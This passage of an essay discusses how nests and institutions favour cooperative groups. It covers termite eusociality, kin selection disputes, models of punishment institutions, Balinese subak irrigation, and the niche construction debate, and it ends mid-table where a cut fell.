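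Nobody can complete the comparison by giving mounds to solitary termites, because every known termite, living or fossil, is social (Korb, 2008, *The Ecology of Social Evolution in Termites*). The oldest fossils are about 130 million years old, whereas fungus-growing termites appeared about 60 million years ago. Their large mounds therefore cannot explain how termites became social, but a simpler kind of nest might. *Termite colonies from mid-Cretaceous Myanmar demonstrate their early eusocial lifestyle in damp wood* describes early colonies that lived inside the wood they ate.

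### Why a young termite stays at home

Biologists call a colony eusocial if generations overlap and some members reproduce little or not at all and instead help raise the young of others. In 1998 David Queller and Joan Strassmann distinguished two advantages that could make such help worthwhile, and they explain both in a later chapter, *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (2007). "Fortress defenders" live in a protected place that they can enlarge and that usually contains food, such as the wood around a termite colony. "Life insurers", such as wasps, bees and ants, have helpless young and must leave the nest to feed them. If a mother dies while foraging, a daughter at the nest can finish raising the brood.

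The case for staying in a fortress is simple. Suppose a mother in a safe nest can raise k young, and a grown daughter could raise another k elsewhere if she survived the journey. If her chance of surviving is s, the two should together raise

k + sk if she leaves, and 2k if she stays and helps.

If a daughter who leaves has a one in ten chance of survival (s = 0.1), leaving gives 1.1k and staying gives 2k. A safer nest doesn't change s, but a daughter who stays there avoids the risk of leaving. This calculation counts a sibling the same as an offspring, which is reasonable for full siblings because they share half of the daughter's genes on average, as her offspring do. It also assumes that the nest has room and food for twice as many young, and that the daughter's help adds a whole extra brood.

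Korb's work on *Cryptotermes secundus* casts doubt on that last assumption for some termites. This Australian species lives in dead mangrove trees and eats the wood. Its workers can still develop into winged termites that leave to found colonies, or into replacements for a dead king or queen. They do not rear the brood, because the young can feed themselves. When researchers added young to nests, workers were no more likely to stay, and the young survived anyway.

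Korb concludes that these workers stay mainly because they might inherit the nest. An individual's chance of inheriting is below 1%, but so is its chance of founding a colony elsewhere. Whether it does better to stay or leave depends on how long the wood will last, which termites can judge from the vibrations they make as they gnaw. When there was less than about 2.5 cubic centimetres of wood per termite, more of them developed wings and left. Kinship made no detectable difference to whether they stayed. More than a quarter of colonies had merged with another in the same tree, so some workers lived under an unrelated king and queen. These workers left no more often than the others.

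Living inside food also delays competition within the family. According to *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?*, a large piece of wood usually outlasts the pair that founded the colony in it. Young that stay therefore take little from their relatives at first, and competition among nestmates becomes serious only as the wood runs out.

The soldiers of *C. secundus* are different because they are sterile, so they can benefit only through relatives. They make up less than 5% of the colony, and colonies reproduced less when researchers prevented soldiers from developing. The wood itself keeps out predators so well that Korb's group found no trace of any in more than 600 colonies over five years. The soldiers mainly defend against other termites in the same tree, blocking the galleries with their plug-shaped heads. Colonies with wider galleries have soldiers with wider heads. Workers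 dig those galleries, so the nest may have affected the evolution of the soldiers' bodies. But the evidence is only a correlation, and differences in growth could account for some of it.

The prospect of inheriting a nest can also make members work less. Strassmann and Queller describe a Malaysian wasp, *Liostenogaster flavolineata*, whose females queue to become the breeder. Once a female is second in line, she takes fewer risks for the others. A valuable nest can therefore keep a group together while weakening cooperation within it.

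### Nest or kinship?

The relative importance of nests and kinship became a bitter dispute in 2010, when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson published *The evolution of eusociality* in *Nature*. They argued that a defensible nest was the cause of eusociality and that close relatedness resulted from eusociality. They noted that in every group with species at an early stage of eusociality, the colonies had built and occupied nests they could defend. These groups include wasps, bees, aphids, termites, naked mole rats and sponge-dwelling shrimps.

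Close kinship alone isn't enough to make a species eusocial. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so full sisters share three quarters of their genes. About 4,000 species of sawflies and horntails have the same system, and their larvae often gather in cooperative groups, but none is known to have become eusocial.

Nowak and colleagues also built a model in which a gene makes daughters stay at the nest. The gene spreads only if workers greatly increase the queen's reproduction or survival while the colony is still small. Once the gene is common, it is easier to maintain. They concluded that relatedness does not drive the process.

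Dozens of biologists signed a reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (2011). They were defending an approach based on Hamilton's rule, which can be written for this case as

(relatedness to siblings) × b > (relatedness to own offspring) × c.

Here b is the number of extra siblings that a helper raises and c is the number of offspring it gives up. A nest can raise b by making help more productive. It can also lower c if the world outside is dangerous, because a helper then gives up few offspring by staying. But b is multiplied by relatedness, so if relatedness is zero, no increase in b can outweigh c.

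*Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (Liao, Rong and Queller, 2015) tested this with a version of the 2010 model. In the original, all helpers worked for relatives, so it could not show what would happen without kinship. The new version moved some offspring to other nests before they decided whether to help. As relatedness fell, helpers had to increase the queen's birth rate by more for eusociality to evolve. At zero relatedness, even a thousandfold increase was not enough.

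Liao and colleagues also found that eusociality evolves more easily than the original paper had suggested. In the main example from 2010, one worker alone contributed nothing, and two together had to raise the queen's birth rate eightfold for eusociality to evolve. If one worker instead contributed half as much as two, a threefold increase was enough.

Nowak and Benjamin Allen objected in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality* that insects rarely exchange young in this way. They pointed out that thousands of species feed their larvae in nests and have the same relatedness between mothers and offspring, but only a few have become eusocial, so relatedness cannot explain which ones did. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that this follows from Hamilton's rule, because if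 relatedness is constant, only benefits and costs can determine which species become eusocial.

Queller and colleagues have the stronger argument. The objection also applies to nests, because those thousands of species have nests too and most remain solitary. A nest must therefore be combined with something else, such as good food nearby or a high risk of death for those who leave. There is also direct evidence that kinship matters. Strassmann and Queller describe a comparison, across wasp and bee species, of colonies that had lost their queen. Some workers began to lay eggs, but fewer did so in species whose workers were more closely related. Relatedness accounted for 62% of the variation among species.

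It is less clear that either the nest or kinship had to come first. According to *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, the ancestors of today's eusocial wasps, bees and ants probably already lived among close relatives, which is evidence against treating relatedness as only a consequence of nesting. Young termites hatch inside their parents' log, so they have shelter and the company of relatives at the same time. A nest may also be a means of social niche construction, because it affects who interacts with whom.

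The evidence from termites fits the idea that staying in the nest and helping the colony have different explanations. *C. secundus* workers may breed later, so they can benefit from staying even among unrelated termites, and the nest can explain why they stay. But it is hard to see how sterile soldiers could have evolved unless their work benefited relatives.

### From a log to a built nest

Termite species that live inside their food have very different societies from those that forage from a separate nest. Korb's figures show the contrast.

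| | Species that live inside their food | Species with a separate nest |
|---|---|---|
| Colony size | 600 to 8,000 | Up to 1–5 million |
| Colony lifespan | 4 to 15 years in most species | Often longer, up to several decades |
| Workers | Can still become breeders | Have a reduced ability to breed |
| Food | Surrounds the colony | Workers bring it from outside |

Korb uses this comparison to suggest how termite societies evolved. Young termites first stayed in a log because it was safe and they might inherit it. As families lasted longer, they met rivals in the same tree, and soldiers evolved. When wood ran short, some species began to forage elsewhere. Food was no longer freely available to the young, so some termites had to take risks to bring it back. Helping to raise siblings became essential only at this stage, and workers increasingly lost the ability to breed.

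If Korb is right, a nest with food inside first kept families together, but committed workers evolved after the food ran short. The log that served as the first nest resembles an ecological scaffold. It is separate from other logs, holds a limited amount of food, and can keep a family in one place before the family has evolved other ways of staying together. Termites that later built nests away from their food replaced some of what the log had provided, which makes them one of the better natural candidates for endogenization through building. The parallel is incomplete because winged termites leave and found colonies without help from the log.

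Korb calls the sequence tentative, and biologists have disputed whether termites originally lived inside their food. The table also can't isolate the effect of the nest, because foraging, larger colonies and specialised workers occur together. Comparing populations of one species could be more informative. Oberst and colleagues report that southern populations of the Australian termite *Coptotermes acinaciformis* live inside tree trunks, while northern ones build mounds next to trees. Researchers could check whether colonies in the two populations also divide up work differently.

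Evidence from other insects also links valuable shelters to defence. Some aphids live inside galls, hollow growths that they cause plants to form around them. In *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid Pemphigus spyrothecae*, soldiers gathered around the gall's opening, while adults that were ready to reproduce stayed far from it. The soldiers also appear to do most of the cleaning and repair. Army ants, however, have an advanced society without a built nest. Strassmann and Queller describe how the workers link their bodies to form a temporary shelter. A nest may therefore be important when colony life begins but unnecessary for maintaining it later.

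### Does the mound decide where termites can live?

If *Macrotermes* colonies depend on the conditions inside their mounds, and their fungi all need similar conditions, one might expect the same features of the climate to limit every species. Seymour and colleagues tested this for six African species. They combined museum and research records with data on temperature, rainfall and vegetation, and ran 100 models per species.

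The most important variables differed between species. Minimum temperature accounted for 91% of the models' explanatory power for *M. bellicosus* and about two thirds for *M. muelleri* and *M. subhyalinus*. Vegetation zone was the most important variable for *M. vitrialatus*. For *M. natalensis*, the amount and seasonality of rainfall together accounted for about half, but this model fitted poorly, perhaps because the records combine two species. Rainfall and vegetation were both important for *M. falciger*.

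This counts against the idea that the fungus's needs determine where all these termites live. The mound could still be important, because species build differently, grow different strains of fungus and live in different amounts of shade. Good insulation could even weaken the link between the fungus's needs and the climate outside. But insulation must have limits, since minimum temperature matters so much to three of the species. One likely reason is that a new colony has to survive for some time before it has a large mound or enough termites to warm it.

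The study also provides little evidence on whether mounds favour colony life. All six species live in colonies, and differences in their ranges cannot show how well termites would do without a colony or a mound.

### Lodgers and heirs

Many animals live in termite nests they did not build. *Macrognathotermes sunteri*, another Australian termite, tunnels through and eats the mounds of *C. acinaciformis*. In Brazil, *Allometric Scaling of Patrolling Rate and Nest Volume in Constrictotermes cyphergaster Termites* reports lodger termites in all the nests larger than 19 litres, but in neither of the two smaller nests (about 10 and 12 litres). The sample was only eight nests, but it suggests that a colony may attract more lodgers as it enlarges its nest. Small and large nests had similar densities of soldiers, so a shortage of soldiers is unlikely to explain the difference.

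Organisms that live in a colony's nest do not necessarily destroy the colony. In *Social insect symbionts*, Hughes, Pierce and Boomsma (2008) predicted that specialised parasites of large, well-protected colonies would evolve to do less harm than parasites of solitary insects or small colonies. They also predicted that these large colonies' helpful partners would become less cooperative.

Solitary insects can also benefit from a termite mound. *First evidence of wasp brood development inside active nests of a termite* describes a potter wasp that raises its young in occupied termite nests. This doesn't weaken selection for colony life among termites. That would happen only if the mound were just as useful to termites that left their colonies.

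Termites that move into an empty mound provide a closer test of whether the mound favours its builders' way of life. Seymour and colleagues suggest that founding colonies may rely more on large, abandoned mounds as the climate warms, because small new mounds give little protection from extreme temperatures. A founding pair could shelter in an old mound immediately, but would need a large workforce to regulate all of it. Old mounds may therefore favour any termite species that forms large colonies.

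## How do human institutions favour the groups that keep them up?

People inherit canals, terraces and walls from earlier generations, much as termites inherit mounds. They also inherit rules about who may use these things and who must repair them. An institution is a set of shared rules, with means of enforcing them, that people make and maintain. It is part of a person's environment because it changes the results of what that person does. Taking extra water from a canal benefits someone if nobody checks, but not if the village fines people for it.

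People design some of their rules and can change them after seeing how they work, whereas termites cannot deliberately choose a different kind of mound. A good rule may spread because the group that has it raises more children, attracts people from elsewhere, or is copied by its neighbours. The spread of a rule therefore doesn't by itself show that groups with the rule outcompeted groups without it.

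### Paying for punishment out of common funds

Powers and Lehmann (2013), in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, modelled people who can join an institution or stay out of it. They live on 50 patches of land, each of which can support 20 people at first. Those who join either contribute to a public good or free ride. One generation goes like this:

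1. The members on each patch decide how to divide their public good. A share h goes into technology, such as irrigation, and the rest goes into catching and punishing free riders. In the main version, h is the average of what the members want.
2. People have children, who usually inherit both their parent's behaviour and their parent's preferred h. The parents then die.
3. Some of the children move to another patch, chosen at random.

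Everybody starts with a maximum growth rate of 2. Joining the institution reduces it by 0.1, because making rules takes time and effort, and contributing reduces it by another 0.1. Cooperators are therefore left with 1.8. Free riders have

1.9 − (1 − h) × B × (number of cooperators ÷ number of free riders),

where B is the amount each cooperator contributes, 0.9 in the main runs. Suppose a group has 18 cooperators and two free riders and spends 15% of its public good on punishment. It produces 16.2 units and spends about 1.2 on punishing each free rider, whose growth rate falls to about 0.7. At this level of spending, free riders do worse than cooperators unless they make up more than about 57% of the members. If the group spends only 1% on punishment, free riding pays as soon as about 8% of the members do it.

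The money that doesn't go to punishment raises K, the carrying capacity of the patch for members:

K = 20 + 300 × (1 − e^(−0.0075 × h × B × number of cooperators)).

With h at 0.85, 20 cooperators raise K from 20 to about 52. The group can then grow and invest more public good, which raises K again. The benefits level off as investment increases, so with these numbers K stops rising at about 200. Powers and Lehmann found the same tenfold increase in their simulations. When they raised the maximum contribution of technology from 300 to 3,000, groups grew from 20 people to 1,000.

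The institution did not last when everybody lived in one group. Group members all live under the same h, so nobody gains an advantage over other members by preferring a better one. Preferences for h therefore drifted, and when h came close to 1, too little was left for punishment. Free riders replaced cooperators, and investment in technology stopped. People who stayed out of the institution then replaced the free riders, because they didn't have to pay to join.

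With many patches, preferences settled at an h of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Groups that divided their funds well supported more people and so sent out more migrants. The migrants kept their preferences, which moved their new group's average towards that of the group they had left. This is selection among institutions, and it doesn't require groups to fight, die out or split. The simulation shows that the process can work under its assumptions, but some of them make this result more likely. Children inherit their preferences from a parent, and newcomers have as much influence as anybody else. People outside the institution get nothing from the technology, which is plausible for a canal with a gate but not for every shared structure.

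Cooperation was also less likely to take hold when patches could support more people from the beginning, when people moved more often, or when the institution took more resources to set up. If migrants spread at random across the patches, cooperators could reliably get started only where a patch supported fewer than 17 people. Once cooperators made up more than 95% of the population, they stayed above that level in every run. Cooperation depended on groups staying small in the 2011 model of group size, but in this model groups can grow large after cooperation is established, because enforcement grows with them.

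The model is less like niche construction than it appears in one respect, because K depends only on what the present generation contributes. Later generations inherit a larger population and their parents' preferences, but not the canal or other technology their parents contributed to. A version with lasting canals might favour cooperation more strongly, or it might let a generation of free riders live off their grandparents' work for a while.

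There is some evidence that real institutions pay for their own enforcement. Punishing people is itself a public good, so members could leave it to others. Powers and Lehmann cite Elinor Ostrom's account of irrigation systems in Spain that farmers have managed for six hundred years, where monitors could keep a third of any fine they imposed. Villages in Japan hired people to patrol common land and let them demand money and saké from anyone they caught. Members could also remove a monitor who did the job badly. These examples show how enforcement can pay for itself, but they all come from systems that survived. Showing that selection favoured such arrangements would also require following comparable groups without them.

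The population figures also don't isolate the effect of institutions. Estimates for hunter-gatherers are usually below 0.1 people per square mile, compared with 16 to 25 for early farmers who used irrigation. A large rise in carrying capacity is therefore realistic, but farming could have caused most of it whatever rules people had.

### Would people choose a group that can punish them?

Migration between groups is easier to study in a laboratory than over many generations. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people, in seven sets of 12, choose between two institutions. In both, members contributed voluntarily to a pot that everyone in the group shared equally. In one, according to Bownds's (2006) summary, members could also pay to penalise people who had contributed little, and they could reward cooperators.

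To see how large a penalty has to be, suppose the pot grows by half before 12 people share it equally. Someone who puts in 1 adds 1.5 to the pot but gets back only 0.125, a loss of 0.875. A penalty of more than 0.875 for each unit withheld makes contributing the better choice.

In the original experiment, most people avoided the group with penalties at first. Over time they moved to it and contributed heavily, until the group without penalties was empty. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* reports an exact repeat with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. In five of them, the result met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. So the effect is real and fairly general, but the original abstract's description of the punishing institution as the "undisputed winner" is too strong.

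This experiment shows one form of selection among groups, because one institution gained members at the expense of the other. The conditions were favourable, since people could move easily and see what others contributed. The experimenters also supplied both institutions. People who prefer an institution once it is available might still fail to set one up, or to maintain it when the work is hard.

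It is also unclear how often people outside the laboratory punish others at their own expense. Powers and Lehmann think there is little evidence that they do, which is why, in their model, the group pays for punishment from common funds. So the experiment is better evidence that people will accept enforcement than that they will provide it without pay.

### Canals, pests and water temples in Bali

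Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali manage irrigation through associations called subaks, which date from the 11th century or earlier. The farmers in a subak share a water source. A subak usually has 50 to 400 members, often from several villages, according to Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*. The members maintain the canals, agree on when to plant, and fine people who steal water or miss work. They can also cut off a member's water or expel the member. Elected leaders of neighbouring subaks meet at water temples to settle planting dates across a larger area. Households spend a lot of time and money on offerings at these temples.

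The canals and the rules support each other. Many canals cross several subaks, and Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017) argue in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* that these would have been pointless if upstream farmers had taken all the water they wanted. Stephen Lansing and Karyn Fox, who described the system as niche construction in 2011, proposed that upstream farmers leave water for those downstream because it helps control pests. Insects and rats can travel uphill, but if neighbouring farmers all flood and drain their fields at the same times, the pests have nowhere to go.

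Lansing and colleagues explain the choice with a game between two farmers. A full harvest is worth 1, and the upstream farmer always has enough water. If both plant on the same date, the downstream farmer runs short and loses a share δ of the harvest. If they plant on different dates, there is enough water for both, but pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ. With δ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, the harvests are:

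| | Upstream | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Different dates | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Planting together gives the larger total whenever ρ is more than half of δ. Lansing and colleagues conclude that both farmers gain in that case, but in the example the downstream farmer would still prefer different dates. If the upstream farmer gives up water worth 0.2, and it is worth as much downstream, each gets 0.8 and both prefer to plant together. Without pests, the upstream farmer would have no reason to give up water. In a survey of 150 farmers in ten subaks, those upstream worried more about pests, and those in the middle and downstream worried more about water, as the argument predicts.

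A larger simulation put 10,000 farms on a grid with four possible planting schedules. After each harvest, farmers copied whichever neighbour had done best. Within ten harvests, or about five years, blocks of farms with the same schedule had formed, and the average harvest was close to its maximum. When losses from pests and water shortage were in balance, the pattern of large and small blocks resembled satellite images of six regions of Bali. Many different processes produce the same statistical pattern, as Lansing and colleagues acknowledge, so the match is limited evidence that Bali's pattern arose this way. The simulated farms have no canals, temples or subaks, and their schedules spread by individual imitation, with no selection among groups. The simulation therefore cannot explain why people built and paid for the institution.

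An unplanned test came in the 1970s, when the Indonesian government, wanting to export rice, told Balinese farmers to plant new varieties as often as possible. Subaks had to give up setting the schedule. By 1977, the new rice covered 70% of the terraces in southern Bali. Harvests rose at first, but within two years people working in agriculture and irrigation reported chaos in the water schedule and explosions of pests. Harvests began to recover only when farmers went back to planting together.

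The loss of coordination may have done the damage, since the canals were there throughout, but the new varieties and heavy use of pesticides arrived at the same time. *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (Hauser-Schäublin, 2012) cites Vayda, who accused Lansing of failing to consider other explanations and pointed out that the two main insect pests of those years had been much less of a threat before. The recovery is better evidence for coordination than the collapse is, though a comparison between farms that grew the same rice on different schedules would strengthen it. Even then, the evidence would show that farmers depended on the institution in the 1970s, but little about how it arose.

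### Did better subaks outcompete worse ones?

Brooks and colleagues try to explain the whole system by selection among subaks and, later, among networks of subaks. They acknowledge relying partly on hypothetical scenarios because the historical record has large gaps. They have evidence that subaks differed. Each could make its own rules, the effort members put into rituals varied widely, and one disorganised subak had dwindling harvests. The evidence that successful rules spread and displaced others is patchier.

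| How good rules could spread | Evidence from Bali |
|---|---|
| Farmers move to more productive subaks | Little, and property rights may have made moving difficult |
| Successful subaks grow and found new ones | Genetic evidence that people from growing villages settled downstream |
| Badly run subaks fail | A description of one that collapsed after poor leadership |
| Subaks defeat each other in war | None, since wars were mostly between lords and royal families |
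| Subaks copy successful neighbours | Simulations whose results resemble the real clusters |

The founding of new subaks is the most interesting of these because it would amount to reproduction. If settlers took their old rules with them, there would be heredity as well. Genetic data can show where the settlers came from, but not which rules they followed or whether the villages that grew fastest had the best-run subaks. Brooks and colleagues list the missing data, including the link between synchronised planting and yields across subaks, and the rates of copying, migration and population growth. Until someone collects these data, selection among subaks remains a reasonable assumption.

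Researchers disagree about who created the subak, Bali's irrigation institution. Lansing and colleagues cite inscriptions from the 9th to the 14th centuries in which rulers encouraged villagers to build irrigation works and left them to manage the water. Hauser-Schäublin replies that rival dynasties and lords were involved in water management, and that the age of the word "subak" doesn't mean the organisation stayed the same for 900 years. Brooks and colleagues find the case that farmers created it more convincing, but see no need to choose one side.

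Niche construction seems to fit both the farmers' version and the rulers' version, although Lansing and Fox thought it probably didn't fit the rulers'. A canal that people dig on a lord's orders still takes many people's work, and later farmers still inherit it. The important difference is who benefits from the canal.

Today the threat to subaks comes from outside farming. *Where Has Bali's Fresh Water Gone?* (Mondy, 2026) reports that farmland in Canggu, a centre of surf tourism, has shrunk by 60% and that the subak tradition is disappearing along with the rice fields. Good rules for sharing water evidently don't stop people from building on the fields. According to *DPRD Bali Dorong Revisi Perda Subak untuk Tingkatkan Bantuan dan Lindungi Pertanian* (2026), members of Bali's legislature want to revise the island's subak law so that subaks get more public money. A subak that survived on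 public money would be doing the opposite of endogenization, since it would be replacing its own support with outside support.

### Building the world that children learn in

Irrigation is too recent to explain why humans cooperate so much more than other apes. Sterelny (2014), in *Constructing the Cooperative Niche*, argues that they do so largely because they rebuild their environment more than other great apes do. Humans make tools and other technology that change how the physical world affects them, and they also shape the information the next generation encounters.

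Adults arrange much of what children learn, often without formal teaching. Sterelny thinks formal teaching became intensive only recently. Children watch adults at work, practise in safer places under supervision, and play with toys and use tools that help them learn by trial and error. They pick up practical skills, as well as values and expectations about how people should treat one another. When they grow up, they can provide similar conditions for their own children.

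Such an environment meets the persistence condition well, because every generation grows up in it and then renews it. It could also favour cooperation without selection among groups. Parents who arrange good conditions for learning help their own children first, and children who know what others expect of them are more likely to find partners willing to cooperate.

However, the comparison with apes is weak evidence for the causal claim. Humans differ from other great apes in many ways, and Sterelny accepts that the explanation has several parts. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already cooperate can build more. Researchers could check the archaeological record for whether cooperation or building came first, or compare human groups that rebuild their surroundings to different degrees.

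### Rules that last without helping their members

Enforcement can preserve a bad rule as easily as a good one. Suppose a rule costs each member $1 a year and benefits nobody, and the fine for breaking it is $2. Each member is better off obeying, even though everyone would be better off without the rule. If members also fine anyone who fails to punish, nobody has a reason to stop enforcing it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups".

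Competition with other groups could eliminate the rule, but only if some groups lack it and do better as a result. This is more likely if people can leave. In the 2006 experiment they could change groups easily, whereas a Balinese farmer might have had to give up land. Harmful rules should therefore last longest where leaving is hard and neighbouring groups have the same rule, because selection among groups is weak there.

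The planting policy of the 1970s is a mild example. Brooks and colleagues report that people called farmers backward and unpatriotic if they kept to the old ways. Continuous planting was still causing trouble in one of Bali's main rice districts in 1985, years after the first reports of damage. The pressure came from a national government competing in world markets, and farmers bore the losses. The farmers eventually reversed the change, probably more easily because they remembered an alternative that had worked.

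An institution can also make a group stronger while most of its members gain nothing. If better irrigation raises a territory's harvest from 100 to 120 and its lord raises the tax from 10 to 30, the farmers still keep 90, but the lord can afford a larger army. Brooks and colleagues suggest that Balinese rulers who managed water well could have outcompeted their rivals in this way. Small kingdoms in southern Bali appeared and disappeared within decades in the 18th century, so there was plenty of competition, but it is an assumption that the ones with better irrigation tended to win.

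Powers and Lehmann also tried a version of their model in which one leader decides how much to spend on punishment, and the results were much the same. But the leader cannot keep any of the public good, so this version doesn't address exploitation by leaders.

Copying creates a different problem, because a village whose neighbour copies its rules keeps everything it had except its lead. A colony that moves into an old mound, by contrast, takes the mound over. If a subak harvests 10% more than others because of a new rule, it can support more people and found more subaks, but only until the others adopt the rule too. The rule then becomes more common, but the group that devised it may have no more successors than any other. Groups can even free ride on one another's experiments by waiting to see what works.

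How much this matters depends on how well outsiders can copy. A planting date is much easier to imitate than a system of meetings, fines and temple rituals, and Brooks and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how such complex institutions pass from one group to another. When copying works, it can be very fast. In a 1993 simulation where each Balinese subak imitated its most productive neighbour, stable clusters formed in as little as eight years, far too soon for differences in birth rates to have had much effect.

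## Does the idea add anything to ordinary natural selection, and how can it be tested?

Critics of niche construction theory argue that ordinary natural selection already explains biofilms and termite mounds, and that the theory only renames known facts. Their reason is that bacteria make matrix and termites build largely because of inherited genes, whereas farmers can copy a planting date from their neighbours. Uller and Helantera (2017) ask whether the effects of niche construction are "add-ons" to evolutionary theory or a reason to see it differently, and note that other biologists have passionately rejected the second view.

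### A dam as part of the beaver

The critics' main alternative is the extended phenotype, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1982. An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as teeth or fur, and Dawkins extended it to include the genes' effects outside the body. If beavers with a certain gene variant build better dams and raise more young as a result, the variant spreads and dams improve, so dams evolve in the same way as teeth. As Wells explains in *The extended phenotype(s)*, niche construction theory treats an animal's artefacts as part of its environment, while Dawkins groups them with its genes.

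In 2004 Dawkins wrote that niche construction "is a phrase that should be abandoned forthwith". A biofilm's matrix fits his own account well. On soft agar, cells that make a lot of matrix leave more descendants than cells that make none, so genes for making it should spread there. Nothing else seems necessary to explain the matrix.

*The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) sets out the wider dispute. Kevin Laland, a leading advocate of the theory, wrote the paper with four sceptics. All five agree that organisms change their surroundings and that this affects selection. The sceptics define evolution as change in the frequency of DNA sequences in a population, and they count four processes that produce it: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift, which is change by chance. A dam or a dairy herd can affect which genes selection favours,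 but so can a drier climate. The sceptics consider it a category error to list a cause of selection as a further process alongside selection.

They also point out that biologists have studied such effects for decades under other names, such as in research on social behaviour and on species that evolve in response to each other. The models of cooperation support this point. Powers and colleagues needed only two genes and ordinary selection to show how small, cooperative groups could evolve, and Lehmann used the standard methods of kin selection to work out when builders benefit from making a nest that others will inherit.

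### What advocates say this leaves out

*Multiple routes to adaptation*, written by advocates on the field's own website, objects to critics treating niche construction as fully explained by earlier selection. Laland and colleagues accept that many artefacts are extended phenotypes, but list three things that Dawkins's concept doesn't cover.

The extended phenotype concerns how a beaver dam affects selection on the genes for building dams. A dam also changes selection on many other beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease, and continues to do so after its builders have died. Behaviour that changes selection need not have a genetic basis. People learned to farm from other people, and by growing and eating starchy foods they created selection for extra copies of a gene for a starch-digesting enzyme in saliva.

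All three points apply to groups. A termite hatches in a mound it did not build, and farmers inherit canals without inheriting genes for digging them. Dawkins's account fits institutions worst, because groups with the same genes can have very different rules. But a sceptic doesn't need the extended phenotype here, and can treat rules like any other part of the environment, even though people made them.

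The sceptics think standard theory can handle the other cases too. Laland agreed that niche construction theory makes no prediction that standard theory could not make in principle, but added that the same is true of many useful theories, including kin selection. Laland thinks a theory can be useful because it leads people to study things they would otherwise overlook.

The history of dairy farming is the best example in the 2014 paper. People kept dairy animals before the gene variants for digesting milk in adulthood spread. Some biologists long believed the reverse, and researchers sympathetic to niche construction, or to the related idea that genes and culture evolve together, helped to correct them. Sceptics rightly reply that ordinary selection explains this order just as easily, but a theory that leads people to check the order of events is still useful. It seems fair to conclude that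 niche construction has been a productive way of looking at evolution and that nobody has shown it to be a separate evolutionary process.

The two sides do disagree on one prediction, which is whether organisms tend to change their surroundings in their own favour. Laland expects them to do so systematically, at least in the short term, because selection or learning would eliminate habits that did more harm than good. The sceptics see no reason to expect a general tendency in either direction. Parasites that compete for a host's resources, for example, can kill the host sooner and so destroy their own surroundings. Both sides think evidence could settle this, although they disagree about how easy that would be.

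Whether a structure sustains a group's way of life is a separate question. A sceptic can accept the question because it concerns only ordinary selection. The sceptics' arguments are a good reason not to assume that a structure sustains the group's way of life just because the group built it.

### Is selection different in surroundings that organisms make?

Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020), in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, looked for a systematic difference using published measurements of selection in wild populations, called selection gradients. A gradient of 0.2 for leg length means that animals whose legs are one standard deviation longer have about 20% higher relative fitness, with the other measured traits held constant.

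Clark and Deffner classified each gradient without seeing its value. They counted the source of selection as constructed if it consisted mainly of things that organisms had made or chosen and kept within limits, such as nests or burrows. They classed other sources as either unconstructed, such as the weather, or mixed. Their classifications agreed closely. Laland, also a co-author, notes in *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* that another member of the team, John Endler, described himself as a sceptic about niche construction.

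The team predicted that selection from constructed sources would be weaker and would vary less. A nest that stays warm in both mild and harsh years should make survival depend less on how well a chick copes with cold. To express variation from year to year, they used the average difference between two randomly chosen years. If gradients for a trait have a standard deviation of σ across years, this is

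2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ.

So if σ is 0.10, two random years differ by about 0.11 on average, and if σ is 0.05, they differ by about 0.06.

Selection from constructed or mixed sources did vary less from year to year than selection from unconstructed sources. The 99% credible intervals (ranges that, under the model, have a 99% probability of containing the true values) did not overlap. When the researchers misclassified a random 10% of the data, the 95% intervals still did not overlap in 98.3% of 1,000 trials. Selection from constructed or mixed sources was also weaker on average, but the difference was modest, and the ranges partly overlapped when the two categories were combined.

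The evidence on variation from place to place was much less reliable. It came from 257 gradients, and the result reversed when Clark and colleagues used only studies that had measured both kinds of source. A third measure, consistency, is the share of all variation that lies between traits and study systems rather than between years or places. Consistency hardly differed between the two kinds of source, probably because constructed sources reduced both kinds of variation. For example, if variance between systems falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and variance between years falls from 0.02 to 0.01, consistency stays at two thirds.

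The biggest weakness is that the analysis has few clear cases. Only 48 of the 1,045 gradients measured over several years came from purely constructed sources, and these came from three studies. In the main analysis, 443 of the 491 gradients on the constructed side came from mixed sources. The classification also depended on the original researchers having correctly identified what caused the selection. Clark and colleagues call their analysis provisional.

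Even a firmer result would not refute Dawkins. Clark and colleagues expected steadier selection because they assumed that earlier selection had shaped nest building to keep conditions within limits, and Dawkins could assume the same. They also found reduced variation when animals lived in another species' constructions or merely chose a suitable place, so the steadiness of the surroundings seems to matter more than who made them. The study is better evidence for Laland's claim that organisms tend to regulate their surroundings than for the claim that this is a separate evolutionary process.

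We can conclude even less about groups from it, because the gradients measure selection on traits of individuals. A steady nest could weaken selection on how well chicks tolerate cold without changing how worthwhile it is to live in a colony. A structure that sustains a group must create or strengthen selection for group life, which is a different effect from the one Clark and colleagues measured. Both effects could occur in one nest. Laland and colleagues expect nest building to create selection for defending and maintaining the nest, and niche construction theory predicts that new kinds of construction can strengthen selection. Clark and colleagues found only eight gradients for new kinds of construction, too few to test this prediction.

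### Changing, choosing or adjusting

Part of the trouble is that "niche construction" covers so much. Besides building and moving, some writers even include changes in the organism itself. Trappes, Nematipour and colleagues, in *How Individualized Niches Arise*, propose three separate terms:

| Term | What the individual does | Example |
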